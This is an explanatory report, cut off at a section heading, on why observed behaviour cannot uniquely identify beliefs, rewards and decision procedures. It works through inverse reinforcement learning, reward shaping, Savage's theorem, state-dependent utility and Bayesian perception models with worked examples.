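# Why behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs, desires and rationality, and what this means for world models of human data

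## Explaining a choice by what a person wants, believes and how they decide

Everyday explanations of behaviour mention what a person wanted and believed. For example, a man crosses the road because he wants a newspaper and thinks the kiosk opposite sells them. Such explanations usually leave out how the person gets from wants and beliefs to an action, whether by careful weighing, by habit or in a moment of inattention. Several fields try to infer wants, beliefs or ways of deciding from behaviour. Economists estimate preferences from purchases, psychologists study how people infer one another's mental states, and since 2000 computer scientists have worked on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what an agent wants from what it does. All of them face the same difficulty because quite different combinations of wants, beliefs and ways of deciding can produce the same behaviour.

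Researchers often estimate what people want, what they believe and how they decide in order to predict their choices under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and computer science, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time and with little variation, so past sales reveal little about what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then computed how people with those wants would behave under other tax rates. Such a forecast depends on estimating the wants correctly. If several sets of wants fit the sales figures equally well, they may still lead to different forecasts for a lower tax.

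### Policies, rewards, beliefs and planners

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. It describes behaviour but not the reasons for it. Someone who knew a commuter's full policy could predict which train she would choose each morning without knowing why.

A reward function represents what a person wants by giving a numerical value to each action in each situation. Economists mostly call this "utility". Her subjective beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to states and outcomes, and they may be wrong.

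The remaining part of the explanation is how the person decides. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this the planner, a decision procedure p that turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). The planner includes all of a person's rationality and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, and is then called a decomposition of π. Because this scheme has only a planner and a reward function, a false belief has to be part of the planner. Much of the work in economics and psychology lists beliefs separately, which is worthwhile because it distinguishes someone who has the facts wrong from someone who reasons badly from the right facts.

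The most common planner, called "softmax" or "Boltzmann rationality", gives each action a probability proportional to exp(k × expected value). The expected value is the average reward over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent believes each outcome is. The number k measures how consistently the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. At k = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as k grows it gets closer to always choosing that action.

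### Inferring a mind from a walk

The usual tool for running the explanation backwards is Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in. Each hypothesis also has a likelihood, the probability that it gives to the data that did come in. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, yields the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis in the light of the data. If θ is a complete description of an agent and a is the agent's actions, then

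P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ).

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested how well this describes the way people interpret each other. They showed participants animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, he can see a Korean truck near his office, but he walks past it and around the building. He finds a Lebanese truck in the far parking spot, turns back and goes to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although there was no Mexican truck in the scene.

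A Bayesian program came to the same conclusion. Its prior spread probability roughly evenly over many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs, and its likelihood came from a softmax planner. A student who liked Korean food best would probably not have walked past the Korean truck, and one who wanted Lebanese food would have stayed when he found it, so both hypotheses become less probable. But the inference works only if the student pursues what he wants fairly efficiently. If he reliably avoided his favourite food, the same path would be evidence of different tastes.

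In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) loosened that assumption. An agent in their model has a utility function, a belief about the world, possibly a bias towards immediate pleasure, and some random noise, and their program infers all of these together. In one scenario, an agent takes the long way to a vegetarian café when the short way leads past a doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation or choosing more or less at random. If a noodle shop is closed that day, she may also have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. How much she likes noodles strongly affects how well the model fits her behaviour if she expected the shop to be open, but has no effect if she knew it was closed.

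One walk can be explained in several ways partly because it is only one walk. Identifiability concerns the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The economics dictionary entry *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) gives the standard definitions. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible observation, and a model is identifiable if no two distinct hypotheses in it are observationally equivalent. A single quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent hypotheses, so a model that is not identifiable can still contain identifiable quantities. A quantity is partially identifiable if the data can only narrow it down to a set of values.

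Whether we can tell two hypotheses apart depends on the kind of data we have. Asking a question or changing the situation may separate hypotheses that no amount of watching could.

### World models of human data

A world model is a probabilistic model of how the world produces the data it receives. When the data are messages, purchases or lab reports, each item depends on what somebody knew and wanted, so a good explanation needs latent variables (quantities that nobody observes directly) for that person's knowledge and aims. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) generated 10,000 short documents from three kinds of imaginary author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed a different set, and some believed both, including the contradictions. He then trained a small language model on the documents without telling it who had written what. Halfway through a document,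 a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy, since knowing what an author believes helps to predict what the author writes next. Other designs represent hidden causes explicitly. The main one in this report is the Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its world model as generating causal theories to explain observations. Such a system can never observe people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that in general the best one can do is infer their probability.

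### Maya and the two cafés

Suppose Maya passes near café A every morning, at a spot where she cannot see whether it is open. She either turns off to A or walks on to café B. Over many mornings, she goes to B 88% of the time.

Let v_B = 3 be what B is worth to her after the walk. Café A is worth v_A if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Her subjective belief that A is open is q, so turning off to A has an expected value of q × v_A. With a softmax planner of consistency k, her policy is

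P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(v_B − q v_A))).

Here are four accounts of Maya. The last one reverses the sign of every value, B's included.

| Account | q | v_A | v_B | k | k(v_B − q v_A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 | 0.88 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 | 0.88 |
| H3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 | 0.88 |
| M | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 × (−3 + 1) = 2 | 0.88 |

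The agreement is exact. All four accounts put the number 2 into the same formula, which returns 0.8808 every time.

In H1, the explanation most people would give first, Maya likes B better and knows that A is open, but still sometimes goes to A.

Under H2 she values A more than three times as much as B, but walks on because she is nearly sure that A is shut. A friend who told her that A was open would help her a lot under H2 and hardly at all under H1. Economists have long known that preferences and expectations can offset each other in this way. They usually infer how people decide from the choices they make, assuming that people form probabilities and maximise expected utility. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that many combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the same choices.

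In H3, Maya values A almost as much as B, but she acts on the small difference more reliably than in H1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) contains the general result that choice probabilities stay the same when we multiply all values by a positive number a, add any constant and divide the consistency by a. Halving H1's values and adding 1.5 leaves B at 3 and moves A from 1 to 2. Doubling k makes up for the halving, so H3 has the same choice probabilities as H1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that choices identify only the product of consistency and reward scale, so the "right" consistency has no meaning until someone fixes the scale.

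H1 and H3 differ in more than their units, because Maya's scale has two fixed points, 0 for a closed café and 3 for B. On that scale, A is worth a third of B under H1 and two thirds under H3. The only reason we cannot use the fixed points to distinguish the accounts is that Maya is certain in both that A is open, so she never has to weigh the closed café against anything.

Under M, Maya would rather go to A, but her planner tends to choose whatever she likes less. This construction comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). If the negated planner is given a negated reward function, the two signs cancel and the result is the original policy, −p(−R) = p(R). Hardly anyone would believe M of a real person, but the recorded mornings fit it exactly as well as they fit H1, so the reason for doubting it has to come from outside those records. *Data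 Engineering for Cognitive Economics* (Caplin, 2021) makes the broader point that economists cannot identify mistakes or imperfect information from standard choice data.

Even the 12% of mornings on which Maya goes to A have two possible explanations. A psychologist may treat them as lapses. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, and her choices look random because they depend on temporary circumstances that she can see and the observer can't, such as rain or a friend waiting at A. Under standard assumptions about those circumstances, both explanations lead to the same softmax formula.

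Nor are there only four accounts. The odds of B against A are exp(k(v_B − q v_A)), so a known policy fixes one number:

k(v_B − q v_A) = 2.

With v_B held at 3, that is one equation in three unknowns. For any belief q above zero and any positive k, some value of v_A satisfies it. For example, q = 0.5 and k = 1 require v_A = 2. In Dufour and Hsiao's terms, the combination k(v_B − q v_A) is identifiable, but q, v_A and k individually are not. Observing another thousand mornings would give a more precise estimate of the 0.88 but would not determine the three values separately.

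Outside knowledge helps to some extent. Suppose an observer knew that k = 1. Then q × v_A = 1, and since q is a probability and cannot exceed 1, v_A must be at least 1. The observer could rule out that Maya is indifferent to café A, but could not tell whether she likes it mildly or strongly, so the value of A would be only partially identifiable.

Real people face more than two options and do more than repeat one choice, which can help but doesn't remove the problem. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers who choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe to be closed, and trained a neural network to recover their beliefs and desires from their routes. They trained and checked the network against the walkers' true mental states, which the simulator recorded but which nobody has a record of for Maya.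 They don't claim that routes alone identify those states, and they note that any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many possible mental states.

Her case raises two questions. How much can we infer about a person's wants, beliefs and way of deciding from their behaviour, either alone or with added assumptions? And where these remain uncertain, what should a posterior over them look like?

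## Many rewards fit the same behaviour even when beliefs and planning are known

In the café example, an observer who knows what Maya believes and how she decides can work out her reward from her choices. With q = 1, k = 1 and café B worth 3, the equation k(v_B − q v_A) = 2 has a single solution, v_A = 1. But Maya's choice of café has no effect on the next day, whereas most choices affect which choices come later. A person may therefore choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. Behaviour depends only on the two combined, so even unlimited data cannot separate them.

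### Choices that lead to other choices

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), transition probabilities p(s'|s, a) and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. The term p(s'|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. A reward t steps from now counts β^t times as much as the same reward now.

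Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, meaning the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) V(s'),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The first term is what the action brings now and the second is where it leads. To know the agent's beliefs, in this model, is to know the p that the agent has in mind.

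Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, assumed a perfect planner that always takes a highest-value action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem. A reward function is consistent with the observed policy exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which require the agent's action in each state to be worth at least as much as every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another kind of trivial solution, in which the agent is rewarded only for the actions it in fact takes. For example, if the agent gets one point for each action its policy chooses and nothing for any other, that policy is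 optimal.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity covers constant rewards, which make every policy optimal, and rewards that differ only by shifting or positive rescaling. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and a perfect planner would behave identically under both in any environment. "Experimental" ambiguity, which is more serious, arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched. Amin and Singh prove that the first kind is unavoidable, and that an observer who is free to choose new environments can sometimes eliminate the second.

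Their definition of success excludes the agent that wants nothing. An IRL algorithm succeeds if it recovers every non-constant reward, and it may return anything when the true reward is constant. Consistent behaviour is a more natural reason to doubt that an agent is indifferent, since someone who didn't care would be unlikely to do the same thing every day.

### What softmax noise reveals

A softmax planner captures that thought. When all actions have equal value it chooses them equally often, so a zero reward fits only random behaviour. The noise also tells the observer how much better one action is than another, where a perfect planner shows only which is best. And if the observer knows the consistency k, the scale of the rewards is no longer free. Let k = 1. For an agent that allows for its own future randomness, the equations are

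V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions, and

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state removes V(s):

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The policy therefore determines every difference between action values within a state, but says nothing about their common level. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and lower all the action values in state s by h(s). The differences stay as they were, and so does the policy. V(s) falls by h(s) as well. To find the reward behind these lowered values, subtract the discounted future from them:

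r_h(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − h(s)] − β Σ p(s'|s, a) [V(s') − h(s')]

= r(s, a) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) h(s') − h(s).

So r_h fits exactly as well as r for any h. Computer scientists call the change from r to r_h potential shaping, or reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it also leaves a perfect planner's optimal policies unchanged. The change subtracts h(s) when the agent leaves state s and adds h(s') when it arrives at s'. Along any path, the term added on arriving at a state cancels with the term subtracted on leaving it. Only −h of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every route from there.

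Cao and colleagues prove that there are no other solutions of this kind. For a given policy, transition probabilities and discount factor, each choice of state values V determines exactly one reward function, so the ambiguity is one free number per state.

One member of the family deserves special mention. Setting h equal to V gives

r_V(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = log π(a|s).

The logarithm of the policy is always a reward function that explains the policy. Under this reward, the agent likes each action exactly as much as it tends to take it. Every state is then worth zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. This is a degenerate decomposition, which fits trivially because it assumes the agent wants whatever it does. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits the data perfectly but still differs from the true reward.

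### The flat and the cabin

Suppose Maya divides her time between a city flat and a lakeside cabin. Each day she either stays where she is or drives to the other place, and she knows the drive always succeeds. Her discount factor is 0.5 and her consistency is 1. Wherever she is, she chooses the cabin for the next day 88% of the time. Here are three reward functions that produce this behaviour.

| Place and action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 (log π) | Probability |
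|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, stays | 0 | 0 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| Flat, drives to cabin | 0 | 3 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| Cabin, stays | 4 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| Cabin, drives to flat | 4 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |

Under Reward 1, Maya likes the cabin. A day that begins there is worth 4 whatever she does next, and a day that begins at the flat is worth nothing. Because tomorrow counts half as much as today, choosing the cabin is worth 2 more today than choosing the flat, which gives the 88%.

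Reward 2 comes from Reward 1 by shaping, with h = 6 at the cabin and 0 at the flat. Under Reward 2, Maya loves the drive out, mildly enjoys staying at the lake and hates driving home. Being at the cabin is worth 2 less to her than being at the flat. If she is at the flat, driving out gains her 3 now and loses her 1 in discounted future value, again a net gain of 2. If she is at the cabin, staying gives her 3 more than leaving now and 1 less later, which is also a net gain of 2. If we could ask Maya where she would rather wake up tomorrow, she would answer "the cabin" under Reward 1 and "the flat" under Reward 2, but we can't tell from her daily choices which answer she would give.

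Computer scientists and economists such as Hotz and Miller (1993) reached this result separately, as Rawat and Rust recount. Economists derive the softmax formula by assuming that some circumstances affecting the choice are hidden from the observer, like the rain on Maya's way to the cafés. Computer scientists, who wanted machines to learn from demonstrations, derived the same formula by assuming that the agent values keeping its choices random. Both approaches also use the same equation for V, so both leave the same h undetermined.

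Economists usually supply the missing number for each state by assuming that they know the reward of one action there, called the anchor action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading fiction in instalments, in which the researchers set the value of giving up on the story to zero. That seems reasonable for readers. But suppose an observer of Maya assumes that staying put is worth zero in both places, which sounds just as neutral. If Reward 1 is the truth, h must then be 8 at the cabin, and the observer will conclude that Maya gets 4 from driving out, −4 from driving back and nothing from a day at the lake. These rewards still fit her behaviour perfectly, which is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

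### How much the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards an observer can't tell apart for three planners: a perfect planner, a softmax planner that allows for its own future randomness, and a Boltzmann planner that applies softmax to values computed as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. For both noisy planners, these are rewards that differ by potential shaping, by how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes when its expected reward stays the same, or by both. For example, if a walk is equally likely to meet sun or rain, a reward of 2 in either weather leads to the same choices as 4 in sun and 0 in rain.

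All the rewards in such a family rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. This is because shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. So a driver who took over Maya's travel decisions could plan with Reward 1 or Reward 2 and serve her equally well. The two rewards rank starting points differently, but this doesn't affect which policy is best because a policy doesn't determine where the agent starts. If the environment changes, the two rewards may no longer rank policies in the same order.

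Perfect planners reveal much less about their rewards than noisy ones, because they never make the small mistakes that could show which outcomes matter less to them. We can assign any values to the states, then choose rewards under which the best actions attain those values and all other actions fall short by any amount we like. The observer can recover the best policy, but usually can't tell whether the second-best is nearly as good or far worse. Skalse and Abate show that the ranking of policies can remain undetermined in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

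These results assume that a reward's weight shrinks by the same factor with each step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + ct), for some positive constant c. People who discount this way can change their minds merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. With c = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent now prefers to go home.

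The agent's behaviour then depends on how it handles its own inconsistency. A "resolute" agent sticks to the plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership and never uses it, while a "sophisticated" one foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each. They prove that, for the naïve and sophisticated versions, the observer can again subtract any function of the state from the action values, using an adjusted form of shaping.

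The ambiguity matters more for these agents, because the observer often wants to know something other than what the agent will do next. For example, we might ask whether someone would go to the gym if she weighed the future consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment of bounded length, behaviour is not enough to answer this kind of question. Unless the agent's discounting over the first step matches the consistent rate, every true reward has an alternative that explains the same behaviour but makes a different policy optimal under consistent discounting.

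In Maya's case, the charges and credits in r_h cancel only at the discount factor we used to construct them. If she became more patient and her discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.9, she would choose the cabin 97% of the time under Reward 1 and 77% under Reward 2. Setting h to 10 at the cabin instead of 6 would have given a reward that fits her past behaviour just as well, but under that reward the patient Maya would choose the cabin only 40% of the time.

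### Preferring sparse or simple rewards

When several rewards fit the data equally well, a prior can be used to select one. To break such ties, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the largest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that this rule amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. This prior makes a reward function less probable as the sum of the absolute values of its entries grows, so it favours "sparse" rewards, which are zero almost everywhere.

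Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use structure more deliberately in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They let the reward change over time, which makes the problem harder because a separate h is free at every time step. They first assume that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain it, and they prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. They tested it on ten simulated agents in a 25-cell grid, each with a reward that changed five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all the changes. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded walks, it needed eight million of them to do as well. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only about one. The test measured only when the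 reward changed, not whether the algorithm recovered the reward itself.

Their second assumption is that the reward at every moment is a mixture of the same few unknown features. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at successive times then has low rank, meaning that all its columns are combinations of a few. Finding the lowest-rank solution is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a standard convex substitute. In their test the true features were a home cell and a water cell, and the method recovered both. The rewards it found also led to nearly optimal behaviour in two altered grids. Some ambiguity remained because different sets of features can span the same rewards, so the researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

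These are good results, but the researchers built the simulated agents to have the kind of reward that their priors favour. The experiments therefore show that the methods can find rarely changing or low-rank rewards where they exist, but not whether people have such rewards. In Maya's case, the Laplacian prior favours a reward of −1.33 for staying at the flat, 1.33 for staying at the cabin and zero for both drives, out of all the rewards that fit. The absolute values add up to 2.67, compared with 8 for Reward 1 and 6 for Reward 2. If Reward 1 is Maya's true reward, this answer is wrong, and observing ten more years of the same behaviour would not correct it.

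### Counting the unknowns

So far the observer has known the agent's beliefs and discount factor. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. The missing 10 are the values of the function h, one for each state.

If the observer doesn't know the beliefs either, they add 270 unknowns, because each of the 30 combinations of state and action has ten transition probabilities, nine of them free. The discount factor adds one more, so the observer has 301 unknowns in total and still only 20 numbers to determine them.

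Rawat and Rust make a similar comparison and conclude that behaviour can only narrow down preferences and beliefs unless the economist adds restrictions. Counting alone proves little, because for some combinations of beliefs and patience there might be no reward that produces the policy. Cao and colleagues' theorem rules this out for the softmax planner, because it holds for all transition probabilities and all discount factors below one. Whatever beliefs and degree of patience we attribute to the agent, a family of rewards with ten free numbers reproduces its behaviour exactly. Even if Maya believed that the road to the cabin was closed every other day, some reward function would still have her setting out for the cabin 88% of the time.

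## Trading beliefs against desires in a perfectly rational agent

Whatever Maya believes about the road to the cabin, some reward function combined with that belief would lead her to make the same choice. Beliefs can be traded against desires in this way even when the agent plans perfectly and makes only one choice.

Suppose Ines and Omar each decide in the morning whether to carry an umbrella. The table gives the value of carrying one, compared with going without, in each kind of weather.

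| | Chance of rain | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.2 | 10 | −1 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Omar | 0.5 | 4 | −1.6 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |

Ines thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Omar thinks there is an even chance of rain, but he is less bothered than Ines by getting wet and more bothered by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Both take an umbrella. An observer who sees someone leave the house with one can't tell whether that person has Ines's beliefs and desires or Omar's.

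### Only the products matter

Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and u(x, s) the value to her of option x in that state. A perfect planner picks the option with the highest sum of p(s)u(x, s) over all states. Now take any other probabilities p′(s) that are positive for the same states. Then

Σ p(s) u(x, s) = Σ p′(s) [u(x, s) p(s)/p′(s)].

The expression in square brackets defines new values that, combined with the beliefs p′, give every option exactly the same expected value as before. We get Omar's values from this formula by multiplying Ines's values by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for rain and by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather. If we rescale all her other values in the same way, Omar will also agree with her about raincoats, taxis and staying at home. Softmax noise in their choices would not distinguish them, because they give each option the same expected value and don't just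 rank the options in the same order.

Watching how Ines and Omar respond to evidence doesn't help either. Suppose both know that dark clouds are three times as common on rainy mornings as on dry ones. When they see dark clouds, Bayes' rule triples the odds each gives to rain, so both compare 3 × 2 = 6 in favour of the umbrella with 0.8 against it. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain would make them act differently if both trusted it completely, because it would replace their own probabilities. Ines would still take her umbrella, but for Omar its expected value would fall to 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1.6 = −0.48, and he would leave it at home.

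The traditional way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, held that the terms on which a person would bet on an event reveal her probability for it. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if it rains, and Ines thinks the probability of rain is 0.2 while Omar thinks it is 0.5. If a pound is worth the same to them in any weather, Ines will pay up to £2 for the ticket and Omar up to £5. But suppose Omar only goes shopping on dry days, so a pound is worth 0.4 to him when it rains and 1.6 when it doesn't. A certain pound is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1 to him, and the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2. He will therefore pay up to £2, the same as Ines, even though he thinks rain is more likely than she does.

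### Savage's theorem and its convention

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 seems to rule this out. An "act" in his theory is any assignment of payoffs to states, such as £10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Savage gave a list of axioms for preferences among acts. If a person's preferences obey them, there are a probability p and a utility function u such that she always prefers the act f with the higher value of

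Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the payoff of the act in state s. The theorem also states that p is unique, and that u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Her choices would therefore reveal her beliefs completely.

The uniqueness requires the utility u(f(s)) to depend only on the payoff, so that £10 has the same utility in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that without this restriction, any probability distribution that gives every state some chance can fit the same preferences, with utilities adjusted as Omar's were. An observer could even claim that everyone always thinks all states are equally likely, and no choice would contradict him.

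A person whose utility depends on the state can still satisfy the two of Savage's axioms that seem to test for this. One requires her to rank payoffs in the same order in every state. An umbrella would fail as a payoff, since people want one in the rain and not in the sun, so Savage's payoffs have to be things like money or comfort. The other requires that her preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the size of the prize. Omar, who values money more in fair weather, satisfies both. Multiplying all the values in a state by the same positive number doesn't change their order, and his lower multiplier for rain makes a bet on rain less attractive by the same factor whether the prize is £10 or £1,000. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention that "lacks choice-behavioral implications".

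Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) pointed out a disturbing consequence of this convention, which is that the unique probability it gives can depend on the currency used. Baccelli retells the point with dollars and euros. Suppose that a dollar will be worth one euro if a referendum passes and half a euro if it fails. A woman who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between winning $100 if it passes and winning $100 if it fails. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the two results equally likely. But she could change her winnings into euros, so she is also indifferent between €100 if the referendum passes and €50 if it fails. If a euro is worth the same to her either way, then p × 100 = (1 − p) × 50, where p is her probability that the referendum passes, so p is one in three.

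Before Savage, Frank Ramsey started with an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. Baccelli argues that this doesn't solve the problem. A person may not care whether a coin lands heads but still value money differently when it does. Assuming that there is an event for which this never happens means assuming part of what the observer wanted to find out.

The result of a coin toss rarely changes how much money is worth to someone, but illness does. Someone who buys little insurance against a disabling illness may think the illness is unlikely, or she may expect to have less use for money if she falls ill. As with Maya and café A, the difference between these explanations matters to anyone who could correct a mistaken belief.

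### Defending or replacing the convention

One defence is to treat the convention as a definition. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique once utility may depend on events, and give an economic reason for choosing one distribution as the person's subjective probabilities. Such a definition is harmless for predicting more bets of the same kind, because all the rival representations predict the same bets, but it is less useful for predicting whether a dry day will surprise Omar.

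*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives probabilities and state-dependent utilities together by adding a new kind of evidence, hypothetical preferences. A person says what she would choose if the states had certain stated probabilities, and her actual preferences must be consistent with her answers. In the umbrella case, we could ask Ines and Omar what they would each do if the chance of rain were 20%. Ines would take the umbrella and Omar wouldn't, so we would learn how their values differ and could then work out their beliefs from what they actually do.

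*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probability and so does not guarantee a unique subjective probability. A different system by Karni and Schmeidler does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result. It gives the person a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes come with a state attached, such as a 30% chance of a rainy day with an umbrella and a 70% chance of a dry day without one. Within any single state, the two sets of preferences must agree. People cannot actually choose between such lotteries, because nobody can control the weather. The observer would have to ask people what they would prefer, and someone who insists on learning only from choices would not accept the answers as evidence. The decision theorist Robert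 Nau goes further and holds that true probability makes sense only as a primitive notion, which people have to tell us directly.

The economist Jacques Drèze tried to solve this problem using choices alone. He considered people who can influence which state of the world comes about, which decision theorists call "moral hazard". Suppose that leaving the house an hour early makes rain during the walk less likely. An observer offers Ines many combinations of a departure time with an umbrella or a bet, and works out from her choices how much weight she gives to payoffs in each kind of weather. When she leaves early, she gives rainy payoffs half as much weight and dry payoffs 1.125 times as much.

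These two numbers determine her beliefs. If she started with a 0.2 chance of rain, leaving early lowers it to 0.1 and raises the chance of dry weather from 0.8 to 0.9, and the new chances add up to one. If she started with Omar's beliefs, the chances would go from 0.5 each to 0.25 for rain and 0.5625 for dry weather, which add up to only 0.8125. Probabilities must add up to one, so the observer can rule out Omar's beliefs. If p is her starting chance of rain, only p = 0.2 satisfies p/2 + 1.125(1 − p) = 1. The calculation assumes that leaving early does not itself change how much she minds getting wet.

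Drèze and several later writers concluded that beliefs can be identified from choices only when the person has this kind of influence. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that under the assumptions that make moral hazard sufficient for identification, it isn't necessary, because agents who do not maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem. The early departure example suggests why. A cautious person might have two probabilities of rain in mind, 0.1 and 0.2, and judge every option by whichever makes it look worse. Her choices would then reveal two sets of weights. If an observer rescales both sets by the factors that turned Ines into Omar, at most one set will add up to 1. Her choices therefore reveal more about her beliefs than those of a perfect maximiser of expected utility would, at least to an observer who already knows that she decides in this way.

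### Priors and costs in perception

Psychologists who study perception and movement meet the same problem when they estimate people's beliefs from data. In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears something, forms a noisy impression x of its true size s, and reports an estimate ŝ. A Bayesian observer model explains the report with three components. The prior q_prior(s) describes which sizes the person expects. The likelihood q_meas(x|s) describes how she thinks her senses respond to each size. The loss L(s, ŝ) is the cost of answering ŝ when the truth is s. She reports the ŝ that minimises

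∫ q_meas(x|s) q_prior(s) L(s, ŝ) ds.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that we can multiply the three components by functions φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and φ₃(s) without changing any answer, as long as the product of the functions is the same for every s. For example, we could double the prior probability of all short time intervals and halve the cost of every error about a short interval. This is the same exchange as in the umbrella example, except that it can also involve a third component.

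Researchers can restrict the components by using a theory of how sensory noise arises, by paying people according to a known rule and assuming that they adopt it as their loss function, or by measuring one component in a separate experiment. Acerbi and colleagues developed a method for assessing a design in advance. It starts from a simulated person with known components, then calculates how well other sets of components would explain the data that this person would produce on average. If very different sets explain the data almost as well, the design is poor.

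They applied the method to two familiar tasks. In the first, people reproduce time intervals of about half a second to a second. With the basic design, the estimates of sensory noise and hand-movement noise traded off against each other, and both missed the true values. In the second, a speed-perception task, the method recovered the components fairly reliably. The severity of the degeneracy therefore depends a good deal on the experiment.

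### Throwing short

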